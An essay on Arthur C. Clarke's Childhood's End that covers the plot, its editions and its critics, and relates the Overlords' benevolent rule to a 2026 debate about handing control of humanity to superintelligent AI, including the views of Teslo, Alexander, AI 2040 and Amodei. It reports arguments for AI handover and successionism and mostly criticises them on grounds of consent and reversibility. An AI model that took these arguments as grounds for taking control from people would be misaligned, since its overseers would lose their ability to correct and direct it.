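# Arthur C. Clarke's "Childhood's End" and the idea that AI could succeed humanity

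## The novel and how humanity ends in it

*Childhood's End* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke, published in 1953. In it, aliens far more capable than humans rule Earth for about a century and end war and poverty. Then humanity's children change into something their parents cannot understand, merge into a cosmic mind and leave. The adults die without descendants, and Earth is destroyed.

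A few people who write about AI mention the novel, although no AI rules or replaces anyone in it. They mention it because it combines rule by a kind and superior power with replacement by descendants who share none of our values, and both ideas also come up in arguments about very capable machines.

Clarke calls the governing aliens the Overlords, an ironic name because they serve the Overmind. The Overmind is an immaterial cosmic mind into which many species have already merged, but the Overlords cannot join it. The terms "successor" and "posthuman" come from outside the novel. A successor is a being, or a kind of being, that takes humanity's place, whether or not it descends from humans or shares their values. A being is posthuman if it descends from humans, or began as one, but has changed too much to count as human. The children who join the Overmind are successors. The Overlords are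 not, because they govern for a time and then go home.

### Origin and editions

Clarke wrote the first version in July 1946 as a short story, "Guardian Angel". After several editors turned it down, his agent had another writer, James Blish, rework the ending without telling Clarke, and the magazine *Famous Fantastic Mysteries* printed that version in April 1950. Clarke's own text appeared in *New Worlds* the following winter. *Childhood's End: A Median Stage of Adolescence?* (Samuelson, 1973) found "Guardian Angel" basically the same as Part One of the novel, which covers only the Overlords' first years on Earth. So Clarke added the change in the children and the end of the species when he expanded the story. He began the expansion in February 1952 and had a full draft by December, but he hesitated between two endings and finished the last chapter only in the spring of 1953, a few months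 before Ballantine Books published the novel.

The larger idea has an older source in *Last and First Men* (1930), in which the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon follows the human line through a long series of later species. Clarke was fascinated by the book as a boy, according to *Chasing the Moon*, a history of the space race. Reviewers compared him to Stapledon when *Childhood's End* came out in 1953, and Samuelson calls its group mind a Stapledonian fantasy. The case for influence rests on Clarke's early reading and on the close resemblance between the two writers, who both treat present-day humanity as a stage that something else will follow.

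Editions of the novel differ in their opening but share the same ending. In 1990, two decades after the Moon landings, Clarke replaced his first chapter, about a race to the Moon, with one about a mission to Mars. According to a notice in the 1990 *Childhood's End*, the rest of the text is unchanged from 1953. A 2001 edition restored the old opening and put the new one in an appendix, according to a bibliography in the University of Illinois Press' *Arthur C. Clarke*.

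### The Overlords' rule

The original version opens in the late 1970s, though Clarke gives no year and says only that 1945 was more than thirty years earlier. Two German rocket engineers, once colleagues, lead the rival American and Soviet efforts to reach the Moon. Both are within weeks of a launch when enormous ships appear over the world's great cities. After a week of silence, the aliens announce that they will supervise international affairs to keep humanity from destroying itself. They leave most ordinary government to humans. Karellen, the Supervisor for Earth, deals only with the United Nations Secretary-General, Rikki Stormgren, and speaks to him from behind a one-way screen.

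The Overlords don't let humans see them, and this secrecy feeds a protest movement called the Freedom League. Its leader, Alexander Wainwright, grants that the aliens have brought peace and prosperity but objects that they have taken humanity's liberty. When extremists kidnap Stormgren to question him about Karellen, Karellen temporarily paralyses the captors, then lets them go because he now knows who they are. He also promises that the Overlords will show themselves in fifty years. Stormgren glimpses Karellen at their last meeting but tells no one, and thirty years later he lies about it to a reporter.

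Karellen shows himself to humanity, as he promised. Hank Greely (2013), who worked out the book's dates in Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi*, puts this about fifty-five years after the Overlords arrive, in roughly 2035. Karellen comes out of his ship with a human child on each arm, and he looks like the Devil of European folklore, with leathery wings, small horns and a barbed tail. By then hardly anyone remembers life before the Overlords, and most people accept him.

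Clarke named the middle part of the book "The Golden Age" after the decades of peace and plenty under the Overlords. As Cox-Strong recounts in *Utopian Wasteland*, robot factories turn out so many goods that necessities cost almost nothing, crime has nearly vanished, and people work for luxuries or don't work at all. Art and science decline, and some people unhappy about this start an island colony, New Athens.

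The paranormal is the only human subject the Overlords take an interest in that seems beneath them. One of them, Rashaverak, is reading through the private library of a collector, Rupert Boyce. At a party at Boyce's house, some guests hold a séance with a mechanical Ouija board, and a young scientist named Jan Rodricks asks which star is the Overlords' sun. The board spells out a catalogue number, and a guest named Jean Morrel faints. Jan looks up the number, finds that the star lies in the direction the Overlords' ships take when they leave, and stows away on one of them to a planet forty light years away. When Karellen learns of this, he tells a press conference that humans may one day possess the planets, but that "the stars are not for man."

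### The change in the children

Jean marries another guest from the party, George Greggson, and they settle in New Athens with a son, Jeffrey, and a baby, Jennifer. Soon after a mysterious rescue from a tidal wave, Jeffrey begins to dream of alien planets. Then one night Jean hears a strange, shifting rhythm from the nursery and finds Jennifer lying with her hands clasped while a rattle beats unsupported in the air. George questions Rashaverak and is surprised to learn that the Overlords do not fully understand what is happening either. When he asks what he and Jean should do about their children, Rashaverak tells him to "enjoy them while you may."

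The change spreads from the Greggsons to other families. Karellen compares it to crystals forming around the first nucleus in a saturated solution. Within days, the change reaches almost every child under ten.

Karellen then admits in a broadcast that the Overlords' whole stay has rested on "a vast deception". They had first said they came to prevent humanity from destroying itself, which was true but incomplete. The Overmind had sent them because it knew that humanity was ready for a transformation and wanted someone to see it safely through. They had also come to stop human research into psychic powers, which might have harmed the Overmind. The Overlords lack those powers and can never follow where the children are going. Karellen tells the adults listening that they belong to the last generation of *Homo sapiens*.

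Secondary accounts disagree about when the changes begin. The plot summary in biblio-excerptise's *Childhood's End* puts the first ones about ten years after the Overlords show themselves. Greely allows at least fifteen years and thinks forty more likely. Only the forty-year figure fits with Karellen's broadcast, which comes about a century after the Overlords arrive, a date also given in Shmoop's *chapter 20 summary*. The Overlords show themselves fifty-five years after arriving, so another forty years brings the total to ninety-five.

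The Overlords move the children to a continent of their own, and no more humans are born. Many parents kill themselves. Those who want to leave New Athens do, but most stay, and the island's leaders destroy it with a nuclear bomb. Over the following decades, the rest of humanity dies out through suicide and what LitCharts' *Childhood's End* describes as pastimes that amount to suicide.

Jan Rodricks misses all of this. He travels at close to the speed of light, so he ages about four months while eighty years pass on Earth, and he returns to dark cities as the last man alive. About three hundred million of the children are still there. They have human bodies but nothing else in common with people, and they have wiped out the other life on the planet. Jan learns that humanity is the fifth species the Overlords have prepared. He also learns that the human image of the devil resembles the Overlords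 because humanity's psychic powers had given it a premonition of its own end and of the beings who would be present at it. People had assumed that the image was a memory of an ancient visit.

When the children begin to play with the rotation of the Moon, the Overlords decide it is no longer safe to stay. They offer to take Jan with them, but he chooses to remain and describes the end to them over a transmitter. A column of light climbs into the sky, the ground turns transparent, and the Earth dissolves as the children consume its substance to power their departure. Karellen, beyond the orbit of Pluto, watches his screen go dark.

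### What ends, and what causes it

Humanity's extinction in the novel consists of several separate losses. Births stop first. Greely calls the remaining adults a "zombie species", still alive but unable to continue because every child they had has become something else. The adults then die out, mostly by their own acts, and the Overlords do not kill them. The children's bodies outlast their parents, but their separate identities are already gone because their minds have merged into one. The planet is the last to be destroyed.

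Humanity ends through a psychic change. Karellen describes it as "a transformation of the mind, not of the body" and says it is instantaneous by the standards of evolution. Greely looked for a good biological parallel and found none. He thought the least bad was the North American cicada, which spends up to seventeen years underground, then emerges and transforms in its billions. But cicadas lay eggs and start the cycle again, while the children never come back.

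Machines play no part in the children's transformation. The robot factories of the Golden Age make consumer goods, and as Greely observes, Clarke shows no inkling of the coming computer revolution. No human project brings the change about either, and nobody designs it, votes for it or consents to it. The Overlords came to shut down the only line of human research that touched on powers like the children's.

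It is harder to say how much the Overlords cause the change. They keep humanity from destroying itself, and they guard the children once the change has begun. Samuelson describes them as "midwives", which seems right, since they can neither start the process nor stop it. Clarke leaves open whether the Overmind starts it or only waits for a species to be ready. Everything the reader hears about the Overmind comes from the Overlords, who have deceived people before, and Karellen himself calls his account of its purposes "only a theory".

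### How far Clarke stood behind the book

When Clarke wrote the novel in the early 1950s, he thought the psychic part of its ending might be real. In his preface to the 1990 edition, quoted in Bormgans's (2015) review, he recalled that he had been "still quite impressed by the evidence" for the paranormal and had made it the story's main theme. By 1990 he was "an almost total sceptic", after a long and sometimes embarrassing education. His earlier view was less odd then than it looks now, because J.B. Rhine had spent the 1930s and 1940s running experiments on extrasensory perception at Duke University, and Greely recalls that many people regarded them as serious research.

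Early editions also carry a notice near the title page: "The opinions expressed in this book are not those of the author." Samuelson guessed that Clarke was uneasy about making science fiction readers choose between reason, in the shape of devils, and a mystical surrender of the self. *Childhood's End: Human Nature and Utopia* (2016), a New York University course post, reads the notice more directly, as a rejection of the idea that humans are not meant for the stars. That reading fits Clarke's work at the time. He had published *The Exploration of Space* in 1951 and chaired the British Interplanetary Society while he wrote the novel, so Karellen's ban went against the cause he publicly promoted.

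Clarke's later preface supports this second reading. According to LitCharts, he made clear there that he did believe humanity had a future in space. Duncan Lawie, in a review titled *Childhood's End*, got the impression from the same preface that Clarke had by then moved away from still more of the book's opinions, plainly including those about the paranormal.

The notice is weaker evidence about the ending itself, because Clarke could reject the claim that the stars are closed to humans and still be drawn to the thought of children who reach them as something else. He wrote the children's departure as neither a triumph nor a defeat. When Jan, back on Earth, sees what the children have become, Clarke calls it an end that "repudiated optimism and pessimism alike".

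## Benevolent rule by the Overlords and the question of handing control to AI

The Overlords give humanity about a century of peace without asking permission or explaining why. The case for accepting their rule is that they are more capable than humans, they mean well, people live better under them, and humanity might otherwise have destroyed itself. The novel supports all four claims to some degree, but the last one least.

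### The case for accepting the Overlords

Nobody in the novel seriously doubts that the Overlords are more capable than humans. Clarke's narrator says that fifty years is "ample time in which to change a world", given a sound knowledge of social engineering, a clear goal and power. The Overlords have all three, but they do not fully understand the change in the children and cannot follow them into the Overmind. A human could defer to them as experts on preventing war, but they have no expertise in what should become of humanity and are only following instructions.

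Critics disagree about whether the Overlords mean well. Cox-Strong quotes Mengtian Sun's view that Clarke's aliens are "mostly benevolent" and rejects it. Cox-Strong argues that the Overlords are never benevolent, because they keep Earth in a "holding pen" until its appointed end. This goes too far, because the Overlords neither start the change nor have the power to stop it, so they are not leading people to a death they could prevent. They also show kindness that gains them nothing, such as offering Jan Rodricks a way off Earth even though his report on its last hours may teach them something about the Overmind. They are kind to people while carrying out a mission that serves the Overmind.

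The evidence that people live better is much stronger. Ignorance, disease, poverty and fear have almost disappeared. Education lasts so long that Jan, at twenty-seven, still has several years of college ahead of him, and his skin colour no longer matters, though it would have been a severe handicap a century earlier. The critic Merritt Abrash, whom Cox-Strong also quotes, grants that this society meets many criteria of an ideal one in the secular Western tradition. Cox-Strong objects that people still work for luxuries and that social rank survives. Rupert Boyce, for instance, impresses his party guests with a holographic device that only the Overlords are supposed to have. These complaints are minor compared with the end of hunger and war, although the device suggests that rank now depends partly on the rulers' favour.

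Karellen's word is the main evidence that humanity would have destroyed itself. The 1953 opening, with its race to the Moon, gives the claim some support, but the 1990 opening gives it less because more than half a dozen countries are working together on the Mars mission. Mark Hillegas, in *The Future as Nightmare* (1967), accepted the claim and credited the Overlords with arriving just in time to prevent a radioactive wasteland. Cox-Strong replies that Hillegas worries more about a wasteland that might have happened than about the stagnation and extinction that did. Even if Karellen is right, the danger of war justifies stopping wars but not barring humans from the stars or hiding why the Overlords came.

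### Why art and science decline, and why New Athens does not help

In Clarke's novel, art and science decline for different reasons. The end of strife and conflict also meant "the virtual end of creative art". In science, it seems futile to spend a lifetime on a discovery the Overlords probably made long ago. There are still plenty of technologists, but few people do original work.

The novel's explanation for the decline of science is more convincing than its explanation for the decline of art. Much of the reward of research comes from discovering something new, and scientists under the Overlords can only hope to rediscover what the Overlords already know. The explanation for art depends on an old and doubtful belief that artists need conflict. People in the Golden Age still fall in love, grieve and die, and Clarke doesn't explain why these experiences don't give artists enough to write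 about.

The founders of New Athens hope that artists and thinkers living together with some independence will recover the initiative that the rest of the world has lost. But both of the causes Clarke gives for that loss remain. The world is still at peace, and the Overlords already know whatever the island's scientists might discover. The colony is also independent only as long as the Overlords allow it. Then the change begins among the colony's own children, which leaves nobody to carry on the human culture it was founded to preserve.

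### Objections to their rule, and the replies

The Overlords conceal their real purpose for about a century, and their first account of it leaves out the Overmind. Cox-Strong shows how this harms people by comparing the book with Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, in which humans learn that a hostile fleet will reach Earth in about four hundred years. Liu's humans live in fear and reorganize their societies for war, but being able to prepare gives them hope, whereas people under the Overlords make no preparations.

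In the Overlords' defence, preparation would have been useless and the truth did terrible harm. After Karellen's broadcast, many parents killed themselves, and the residents of New Athens blew up their colony. A century of contented ignorance may well be better than a century of dread. But this defence relies on the Overlords' word that nothing could be done, and they had shut down the one kind of research that might have tested that claim.

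Because the Overlords serve the Overmind, their good conduct is also poor evidence of where their rule will lead. They would end war, feed everyone and keep order if they wanted humans to flourish for humanity's own sake, but they would do much the same if they wanted only to keep humanity alive and calm until the children changed. In probability theory, evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely it is under each. Here that ratio is close to one, so fifty years of peace barely change the odds.

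The Overlords' offer to rescue Jan suggests that they see humans as more than stock to look after. But the offer is evidence only about the Overlords, and the Overmind sets the aim. Matthew Candelaria, in a 2002 article that Cox-Strong discusses, reads the Overlords as British colonial administrators. The comparison fits well here because a district officer could be fair to the people he governed, and even fond of them, while carrying out a policy made in London.

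People also cannot consent to a plan that their rulers keep from them. When Wainwright of the Freedom League complains about lost liberty, Stormgren points to security, peace and prosperity, which doesn't address whether humans gave permission. A better reply is that people often accept authority without full information, as patients do with surgeons, and that most humans were content with the Overlords after fifty years. But a patient knows what the operation is for. People who have never lived under another government, and who believe a false account of this one, have not agreed to what it is really doing. The book's title suggests comparing the Overlords to parents, who don't ask children to consent to their upbringing. But parents give up their authority when the children are grown, and the Overlords never return authority to the adults of the Golden Age.

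Finally, humans have no vote, court or army that can remove the Overlords, and by the time the Overlords leave, only one human adult is still alive to take back power. Defenders of the Overlords can say that a nuclear war cannot be undone either, and that an irreversible rescue may be worth accepting if the danger is great enough. That is true, but their defense then depends entirely on the claim that humanity was about to destroy itself.

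### Dyson and Groves on computing

In early 2019 two writers applied the novel to computing. George Dyson, a historian of technology, borrowed its title for an essay that the website Edge published on New Year's Day. He mentions the novel in two sentences, writing that the Overlords bring many of the conveniences that the "Keepers of the Internet" now deliver, and that the story "does not end well".

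Dyson's own argument is that people are fooling themselves when they imagine someone is still in control of computers. Programmers once controlled their machines by writing every instruction. Then computers multiplied, code began to copy itself, and machines supplied instructions to other machines. His best example is a live traffic map. Once enough drivers follow it, the map steers the traffic it was supposed to describe, and there is no central plan apart from the traffic itself. He thinks search engines have similarly gone from cataloguing human thought to shaping it.

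This is close to the opposite of the Overlords' rule. Earth has a Supervisor with a name, an office and a purpose, and Stormgren can go and argue with him. Dyson's networks do resemble the Overlords in that people come to depend on something they cannot direct. Dyson also wavers on his main point, that no one is in charge, since he writes that the companies that control the flow of information "rule a growing sector of the world".

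James Groves, a major in the Australian Army, sees the book as a warning about surveillance. Groves (2019) stresses that nothing escapes the Overlords' notice and that people soon accept this as normal. In a longer version of his review, also called *Childhood's End*, he compares their rule to that of states that identify people by face and gait and then re-educate them by force. He fears that AI could similarly wear away human decision-making and individual choice.

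The novel supports what Groves says about the Overlords watching humans. For example, Karellen frees the kidnappers he has identified. But Groves also blames the Overlords' surveillance for the gulf between children and parents, and says the children enlarge the Overlords' network. In the book, the children change psychically and join the Overmind, while the Overlords can only look on. Groves's warning about AI and surveillance may still be right, but the novel's ending doesn't support it.

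### The handover debate of 2026

In 2026 people debated whether to hand control to a kind and superior AI. In such a handover, humanity survives but gives AI the power to decide humanity's future. Successionism, by contrast, is the view that AI may acceptably replace humanity. Nobody in the debate appears to mention Clarke's novel, but its premises are much the same as the debate's.

Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large companies. He did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity, but he saw no other outcome once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists, and he thought such rule much better than his real fear, that everyone might die. This resembles the claim that the Overlords saved humanity from itself. In the novel, though, the aliens arrive to prevent a danger they had no part in making,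 whereas in his argument superintelligence is both the danger and the protection from it. His argument therefore also depends on his claim that nobody can stop superintelligence now.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, makes good intentions an explicit condition for handing over control. His essay "Against Against Handover" describes several versions of handover, and Teslo takes him to favour the fifth, titled "God". In the passage she quotes, he supposes that people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned, meaning roughly that it has the aims people would want it to have. He would then prefer to let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and he asks why people should not simply tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

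Alexander's condition that the AI be fully aligned would answer the objections about hidden purposes and unseen masters, since such an AI would have neither. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI meets the condition. The Overlords show how hard that would be, because most people were satisfied with their record but could learn almost nothing from it about the Overmind. A long run of good behaviour would not be enough, and people would need some way to examine the AI's aims directly. The condition also leaves open whose satisfaction counts and whether people could later change their minds. Alexander could answer that a fully aligned AI would care about consent and let people take back control if they wanted to. Perhaps it would, but then every safeguard would depend on people having judged correctly that the AI was fully aligned.

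The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal calls for slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's six authors, says the extra decade would allow time to solve alignment and share out the benefits.

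The plan addresses the objection about concealment through openness, and the worry that a kind AI might serve an unkind master by spreading power. It also tries to keep the transition reversible, which the Overlords never did. This protects people during the delay but cannot guarantee that they could reverse a handover. Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover anyone has given. Life during the transition would somewhat resemble the Golden Age, since in the scenario only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

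Teslo presses the objections about consent and permanence hardest. She cannot see what democracy would mean under such an AI, or at what point most of humanity would agree to it. She also hasn't found a satisfying explanation of how people would stay useful to one another, a worry similar to that of the founders of New Athens. Jack Despain Zhou (2026) gives a small example in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. A friend asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never run the game, but had a world record within a couple of days. Zhou says this gave him the same feeling as Alexander's wish to let a godlike AI arrange everything.

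Forethought published one reply to the objection about consent, arguing for a handoff to AIs that reflect philosophically. It argues that such AIs are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly, and that not handing off would disenfranchise more beings, and more seriously, because digital minds might have no rights at all. One way to hand off would be to give AIs basic political rights, which would be much milder than Alexander's version if humans kept their own votes. But comparing how many beings lose their say under each path does not show that the people who give up power have agreed to do so.

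The number of people who favour handover is uncertain. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay appeared, so the figure is best taken as an impression.

### The November dispute

The argument reached the heads of the AI companies on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if AI can be shown to cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control looks irrational or even unethical, just as it would make little sense for people to keep driving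 once self-driving cars are safer. The comparison works where everyone agrees on what to measure, such as crash rates, but no statistic shows that a machine is better at choosing what humanity should become.

Rivals objected to the conclusion. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in humans. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

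Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." This closely matches Wainwright's objection to the Overlords. Amodei said Axios had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning for talking about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026).

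Observers disagree about whether the denial fits Amodei's record. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Most of the remarks fit Amodei's distinction, since a medical or safety decision can count as a task. The imagined economy is harder to reconcile with it, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

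The distinction also protects less than it seems to. The Overlords left most ordinary government to humans, but the few matters they kept for themselves were enough to settle humanity's future. AI that only completes tasks could gain similar power without anyone voting for a handover, if the tasks were important enough. Amodei sees part of this danger. He wants people to supervise the building of new AI systems and would slow or stop it where they cannot. Yet The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude already wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September.

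Mowshowitz doubts that anyone on either side has a workable alternative to handing control to AI. The only plan he knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. He gives some credit to Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI to monitor and control other AI so that people stay in charge. But Barak's approach requires limiting how fast AI improves, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way to do that.

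## Whether the children at the end are still humanity

A handover would at least leave people alive, but Clarke's ending leaves none unless the children count as people. Critics have disagreed about whether they do since at least the early 1970s. The book gives some support to each of four descriptions of what happens: humanity dies out, gives way to its offspring as every generation does, changes into something else, or becomes part of a larger being.

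### Four descriptions of the ending

Çakır and Karaduman (2025), in *From Utopian Visions to Dystopian Revelations in Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End*, call the whole ending an extinction and reject any idea of a hopeful rebirth. The word fits the adults well. But humanity's children are still alive when the last adults die, and a species that goes extinct in the usual sense leaves no one alive. Çakır and Karaduman's argument therefore depends on their further claim that the children lose their individuality and humanity as they change.

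The novel's title supports reading the change as ordinary descent. Parents expect to die and leave the world to children who want different things, and Karellen tells the parents in the novel that they will have created whatever their children become. But the change affects children who are already born. Jeffrey Greggson is an ordinary boy who goes to school before he becomes something else, so descent cannot fully account for the change. The changed children also have no children of their own, as far as Clarke tells us.

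The case for transformation is that the same children go into the change and come out of it with the same bodies. Some adults already have a trace of the power, including Jean Greggson, whom the Overlords regard as a "sensitive". *Spiritual Growth in Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* (Pekşen, 2021) calls the result a rebirth and reads the destruction of the Earth as a metaphor for giving up old ways of thinking. This reading makes the ending seem kinder than it is, because the adults do not transform, and their deaths are events in the story, whatever else they may stand for. The common comparison with a caterpillar also fails because one caterpillar becomes one moth, whereas several hundred million children become a single mind.

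Absorption fits the Overmind's part in the story, since Karellen believes that it is "trying to grow". LitCharts uses the word "absorption", though it also calls the event the final stage in human development. But absorption doesn't easily explain why the children merge with one another while they are still on Earth and leave under their own power. In a comment on the novelist Jo Walton's essay *Wow! Wait, What?* (2012), a reader named James Davis Nicoll compared joining the Overmind to being eaten, remarking that the contents of his oven also had the potential to become part of him. Clarke doesn't say what joining does to the children. They might be closer to food, as Nicoll's comparison implies, or they might keep some influence within the Overmind.

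These descriptions are largely compatible because they apply to different people at different times. The adults die out, while the children begin to change, first in the Greggsons' nursery, and join the Overmind decades later. *Human Destinies*, a chapter on Clarke's futures, treats extinction and evolution into a new species as alternatives, but both happen in this novel.

### What the children keep

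Whether the children are still humanity depends on what they carry over from their parents. The clearest link is biological descent, since they have human parents and, while they are on Earth, human bodies. They lose those bodies when they consume the planet and become immaterial.

Clarke gives little sign that the changed children remember their earlier lives. Jeffrey's dreams of other worlds spread into his waking life until he stops going to school, and Clarke never shows a fully changed child recognising a parent. The Overmind might preserve what the children once knew, but no character says that it does.

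The children lose their individual identities. When Jan sees them, Karellen tells him that "linked together, they are something much greater than you." That may be true of the whole, but it does not help Jeffrey, who was a separate boy and is now part of something else.

Karellen warns the parents that their children "may share none of your desires or hopes" and may see their greatest achievements as toys. He also calls what they have brought into the world "something wonderful", which the study guide SparkNotes considers little comfort. What Jan later sees supports this warning. In an instant, the children destroy every other living thing around them, perhaps because the presence of other minds disturbed them. They retain nothing of the lesson the Overlords taught early in their rule, when they made the crowd at a bullfight feel the bull's pain so that people would learn not to be cruel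 to animals.

The ending therefore comes close to a complete loss of human values, an outcome in which nothing humans care about shapes the future, even if intelligent beings survive. A possible exception is that the children reach the stars, as Jan and many others had longed to do, but Clarke gives no reason to think the children share that longing.

The children do not return their parents' concern. George and Jean find that they no longer need to look after Jennifer, who seems to feed herself without moving and sometimes shifts the nursery furniture. LitCharts' *Childhood's End* observes that this effectively ends their parenthood. They still care about their children, and Jeffrey's dog mourns for him. When Karellen takes the children away, they never show that they have noticed the parting. He separates them partly because frightened adults, even their own parents, might destroy them,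 and partly to protect the adults.

The children have human ancestry and, for a while, human bodies, but Clarke shows them keeping nothing else on this list. They are posthuman successors, too different from humans to be called humanity.

### Huntington's case for continuity

Huntington (1974) disagrees. In *The Unity of Childhood's End*, he argues that the ending, though tragic, continues the human spirit. He sees in Clarke's fiction a myth of progress with two stages. In the first, people improve their lives through reason and technology. In the second, which he calls transcendent, they turn into a higher form of being that has no use for technology.

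The second stage always follows the first but doesn't grow out of it. Technical progress only shows that a species is fit to go further, and a higher being then brings about the change, so Huntington says that humans reach the Overmind by grace and not by their own works. Nobody can return to explain what the change is like, unlike the philosopher in Plato's allegory, who leaves the cave, sees the sun and can go back to tell the prisoners about it. Huntington connects this with Saint Paul's remark that he put away childish things when he became a man, and in the novel the things put away include the Earth.

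This scheme makes it hard to write a unified novel, because the two stages have little in common. At the end of *2001*, the astronaut David Bowman leaves his machines behind. In *The City and the Stars*, the hero, Alvin, meets a transcendent mind, finds its thoughts meaningless and decides to restore the Earth's deserts instead. Huntington thinks *Childhood's End* succeeds where these books fail because the Overlords connect the two stages. At first they seem to be what humanity could become through science, but they turn out to be stuck where science can take them no further.

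Huntington sums up the structure as a proportion: Humans/Overlords = Overlords/Overmind. The Overmind stands as far above the Overlords as the Overlords stand above humans. But the children then become part of the Overmind, and he concludes that the first and last terms, humans and the Overmind, are "spiritually the same". This cannot be right mathematically, because if humans equal the Overmind, the proportion holds only if the Overlords equal both, and the plot depends on their being different.

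Huntington admits that Clarke is "having it two ways", but he defends the result as art, since a story can form a coherent pattern even when its logic is inconsistent. This is a reasonable defence of the novel, but it doesn't show that anything human survives.

We can also resolve the contradiction without appealing to art, by reading the proportion as a comparison of what humans, Overlords and Overmind are now, and the claim that humans equal the Overmind as a claim about what humans might become. Similarly, an oak seedling is smaller than a shrub but may later outgrow it. But the seedling and the oak are the same plant, and the dispute is about whether the children are still humanity in that sense.

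Huntington's evidence is that the Overmind expresses "qualities potential in mankind". The only such quality Clarke clearly shows is psychic power, which few people would rank first among the things they hope will outlast them. Huntington also weakens his case by saying that the second stage has nothing structurally in common with the first. He is more convincing about what humanity loses. He sees Jan, who values science and risks everything to explore, as the character who shows readers how much humanity gives up.

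### Samuelson's objection to the religious imagery

Samuelson asks in passing whether the children are still "man" but doesn't answer. He complains that Clarke replaces speculation with religious myth just when the reader most needs an explanation. The Overmind resembles God, and the children's change recalls both Nirvana and the Christian idea of becoming like little children to enter heaven. Clarke explains extrasensory perception through the Overmind, which is no less mysterious. Samuelson also objects that the book treats an inevitable event as somehow good, which he thinks has "an orthodox religious ring".

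Samuelson believes Clarke almost forces readers to choose between siding with the Overlords, who are rational and remain individuals, and giving up their individuality for oneness with something like God. Huntington replies in a note that readers have little choice, because in Clarke's myth a species must hold on to reason now to transcend it later. He also prefers "transcendent" to Samuelson's word "mystic", because he thinks the children's state is beyond reason, not opposed to it.

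Huntington may well be right about Clarke's scheme, but his reply doesn't answer the objection. The children rise from the Earth in a column of light, as they might in a painting of salvation, and this imagery matters because it suggests that they are saved. Christians who hope for heaven generally expect to be there as themselves and to know the people they loved, but Jeffrey Greggson no longer exists as a person who could be saved.

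### Why the ending is sad, and for whom

Clarke's other novels of the period usually present children as signs of hope, most famously the Star-Child at the end of *2001*. In *The Overlord's Burden*, Candelaria argues that *Childhood's End* is so much sadder because the sorrow belongs to the Overlords. In his colonial reading, they do their duty far from home, gain nothing from it and watch their subjects go where they cannot follow. Clarke wrote the novel soon after India became independent, and Candelaria thinks it offered British readers a flattering picture of their empire.

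Candelaria supports this by looking at which characters the novel presents sympathetically. Readers see the changed children only from outside. They are naked and filthy, with faces "emptier than the faces of the dead". The Overlords have endlessly analysed the pattern of the children's movements without finding any meaning in it. Jan thinks the Overlords are more human than the children, and the novel's last scene belongs to Karellen. Candelaria points out that the story moves from human adults to human children, while the Overlords become the responsible adults. The title, by contrast, seems to suggest that humanity will grow up.

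This explains the last scene better than the chapters before it, where much of the grief is the parents'. But Candelaria's observation about viewpoint affects how much readers should trust their own horror. If Clarke had narrated the ending from inside the merged mind, it might have seemed glorious, so the children's empty faces are weak evidence that nothing valuable lies behind them. The killing of every other creature is stronger evidence, because it would have happened whichever viewpoint Clarke chose.

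Readers disagree about the result. Goldman (1985), in *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord*, says the academics who see mankind uniting and climbing the ladder of evolution are "legion". Yet Candelaria quotes him as saying many readers would prefer the Overlords' fate if they could choose. Walton says her husband has thought the ending happy since he was twelve and that it has horrified her for just as long. She thinks Clarke meant it as positive but also saw its horror.

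Her readers disagree in much the same way. One says that the human race doesn't end, any more than a caterpillar does when it becomes a moth, and that the real sadness is the Overlords'. Another envied the children. A parent who reread the book cried for the mothers and fathers and was still unsure about liking it. These comments come from a few people who cared enough to write them, so they show a range of reactions but not how common each one is.

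### Four altered endings

Most of these readers agree about what happens but disagree about which facts matter. Changing one fact at a time helps to separate their reasons. The four endings below were invented for this purpose and do not come from Clarke or his critics.

Suppose first that the children remember and love their parents but still merge and leave. This isolates memory and concern for those left behind. George and Jean would still lose their children, but the loss would be more like watching them emigrate for good. Something the parents cared about would also still matter to the beings who inherit the future. But it is hard to make this change alone, because children who loved their parents would presumably try to comfort them and might spare the Earth. This suggests that much of the horror comes from the children's indifference.

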